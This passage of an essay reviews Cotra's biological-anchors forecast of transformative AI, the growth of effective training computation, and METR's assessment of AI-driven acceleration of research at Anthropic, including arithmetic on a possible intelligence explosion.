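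For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that 10²¹ creatures, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, were alive at any one time over a period of 10¹⁶ seconds. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* later used energy consumption to argue that the total computation could be no higher than 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations. This correction is small compared with the gap between the evolution anchor and the others.

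Cotra then estimated how quickly computing would get cheaper, how much companies would spend on it, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and she gave it about an 8 per cent chance of arriving before 2030.

### Training runs since 2020

Google's PaLM language model used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, more than twice the lifetime sum, and it was nowhere near human-level. Companies seldom publish such figures now. Epoch AI's estimate, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, is that the computation available for training grows 3.6-fold a year:

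2.5 × 10²⁴ × 3.6⁴ ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026

Other rough estimates for the largest models of 2026 come to about 10²⁷, or 1,000 lifetimes. Cotra's anchors, however, assume the algorithms of 2020, and each operation now achieves more. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year, as Epoch AI estimates, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP is worth this much in 2020 terms:

10²⁷ × 3⁶ ≈ 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP

That is 70 times the median for the lifetime anchor and less than a hundredth of the median for the short-horizon anchor. AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so the lifetime anchor was probably too low, as Cotra suspected. The higher anchors have not yet been tested.

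### Why 2050 now looks too late

The writer Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in 2026. He thought she had been right that progress would be fairly smooth and come mainly from computing, but he thought her median date was about twenty years too late. By then, the discussion had moved to dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

Alexander relied on a comparison by John Crox, who checked the forecast against Epoch AI's data. Crox also checked a 2023 version by Tom Davidson, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development and moved the median to 2043. Both forecasts expected "effective computation", the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold:

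3.6 (more computing) × 3.0 (better algorithms) ≈ 10.7

The forecasters had assumed that algorithms would improve only about 1.3-fold a year. Over six years, the gap between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold annual growth compounds to a factor of about 700. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the forecast date moved to 2030.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with a halving every two or three years. Researchers have since found that algorithms improve much faster on hard, new tasks than on tasks where people have already made the easy gains.

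The forecast therefore went wrong for a reason unrelated to the brain. At 10.7-fold annual growth, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s would move the lifetime date by about a year. It would move the neural-network dates by about two years, because a network that does more computation also tends to have more parameters to train. Glia could conceivably raise the lowest estimates of the brain's computing power elevenfold, but that would delay these forecasts by only a year or two.

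### Did the brain estimate do any work?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected Cotra's method when it appeared. He saw no reason to think that the computation done by a brain, or by animals' nervous systems over a billion years of evolution, was related to the amount engineers would need to build AI. He also expected someone to discover a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. AI could therefore arrive before 2050 if existing methods succeeded sooner than Cotra thought or if a better method replaced them.

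Alexander replies that no such replacement has appeared, and that existing methods produced results sooner than expected. He concedes that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date. He also defends Cotra's odder anchors, arguing that the high and low ones roughly cancel, leaving an average close to the anchor he finds most plausible.

Some critics of his review think he is too generous. They argue that if a method gives serious weight to the computation of nematodes, its middle figure is suspect even when the extremes balance. They also say that Yudkowsky's new approach did arrive, as models that use more computation to think about each answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 seems to have needed only two or three times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation needed about 100 times as much as the one before. Others answer that long thinking soon costs more than hiring a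 person, so it added a couple of years of progress without changing the underlying trend.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* includes a more specific objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra estimated how far 2020 algorithms fell short of the brain partly by comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would give nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, despite enormous changes in AI algorithms over that time. This is a serious problem because her whole calculation starts from how much computation training would have required with 2020 algorithms.

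Yudkowsky seems to be right that the brain estimate contributed little. The anchors ran from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, which allowed almost any date this century, so the forecast depended mostly on how they were weighted. But the other half of the method, which measured how fast effective computation grows, has turned out to be useful. It would have given a much better date with a better figure for algorithmic progress, which researchers could measure.

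### What success without copying shows

Digital computers now prove theorems and write software, which both take intelligence by any ordinary standard. This is strong evidence that at least those abilities are computable. A program that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis makes it much harder to believe that real mathematics needs an uncomputable ingredient, though it doesn't refute Penrose's argument about an ideal mathematician. The evidence is weaker for abilities that machines still lack, such as skilled movement.

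The success of today's AI partly supports both sides of the old disagreement between McCarthy, who thought the field needed new ideas, and Moravec, who thought it needed faster computers. According to Epoch AI, many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to run them. But better algorithms account for nearly half of the growth in effective computation since 2020, counted in doublings. And nobody had a human-level program to run in 2020, even though Japan's Fugaku supercomputer already exceeded the top of Carlsmith's main range.

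None of this confirms that a synapse count measures the brain's computing power. The published estimates run from 10¹² to 10¹⁷, and computers take about 15 years to cross that range at Kurzweil's pace. A breakthrough during those 15 years would have matched one of the estimates. Spending on AI and the supply of digital text also grew over the same period, and either could explain the timing as well as computers reaching the brain's power could.

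Nor can anyone check the count by measuring how much computing today's AI uses. Suppose a model uses 10¹² parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), at about two FLOP per parameter:

At human reading speed: 2 × 10¹² FLOP × 3 tokens per second = 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s

At 100 tokens per second: 2 × 10¹² FLOP × 100 = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

The model's size is hypothetical but plausible. One result for this model is below Carlsmith's range for the brain, and the other is within it. The model would also store far more facts than any person but be unable to do simple physical tasks such as tying a shoelace, so it isn't clear what its FLOP/s should be compared with.

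### Is AI speeding up its own improvement?

The best evidence on self-acceleration comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

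The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own index of test scores (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it, which would mean that without AI's help the models would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

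People still direct the research and mostly use AI as an assistant. In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison.

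Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it was hard to know by how much.

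Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. METR reviewed the company's August risk report and considered it plausible that models from July had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra, who now works at METR, thought from reading the assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

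On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the doubling threshold by itself. The next day it said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is going.

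Doubling the pace once is not an intelligence explosion. For that, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner. Suppose AI doubles in ability in 12 months, and each later doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the one before:

12 + 9.6 + 7.7 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

Mathematically, ability becomes infinite after five years, so some physical limit would have to stop it sooner. If each doubling instead takes 10 per cent longer than the last, progress keeps slowing down, even with machines doing all the research. METR's comparison of two periods can't establish which pattern will hold. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

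People who expect slower change mostly argue that ideas will get harder to find. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises their case. Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in ability would produce a smaller gain in speed, and that there was no sign of acceleration yet. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that progress had accelerated but that each unit of it required more resources than the last.

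At least for Anthropic, METR's findings count against Naam's claim that nothing has accelerated. Mowshowitz notes that the trend is much clearer when unreleased models, which Naam could not have seen, are included. The findings don't refute the argument about diminishing returns, because a company can move faster for a while by working harder on a problem that is getting more difficult.

Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him on Patel's podcast, puts the chance at more than 50 per cent. They agreed that even a 20 per cent chance is high enough to need a plan.

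The answer to this disagreement depends on how well AI models can design and run experiments, how much computing those experiments use, and how quickly the good ideas run out. Findings about glia have no bearing on it. If neuroscientists proved that astrocytes double the brain's computing power, Anthropic's models would go on improving at the same rate. Machines are already helping to design their successors, which Vinge feared might never happen, and they do it with units far simpler than a neuron. A learning rule discovered in astrocytes might give engineers another idea to try, but they still wouldn't know whether the next idea will be harder to find.
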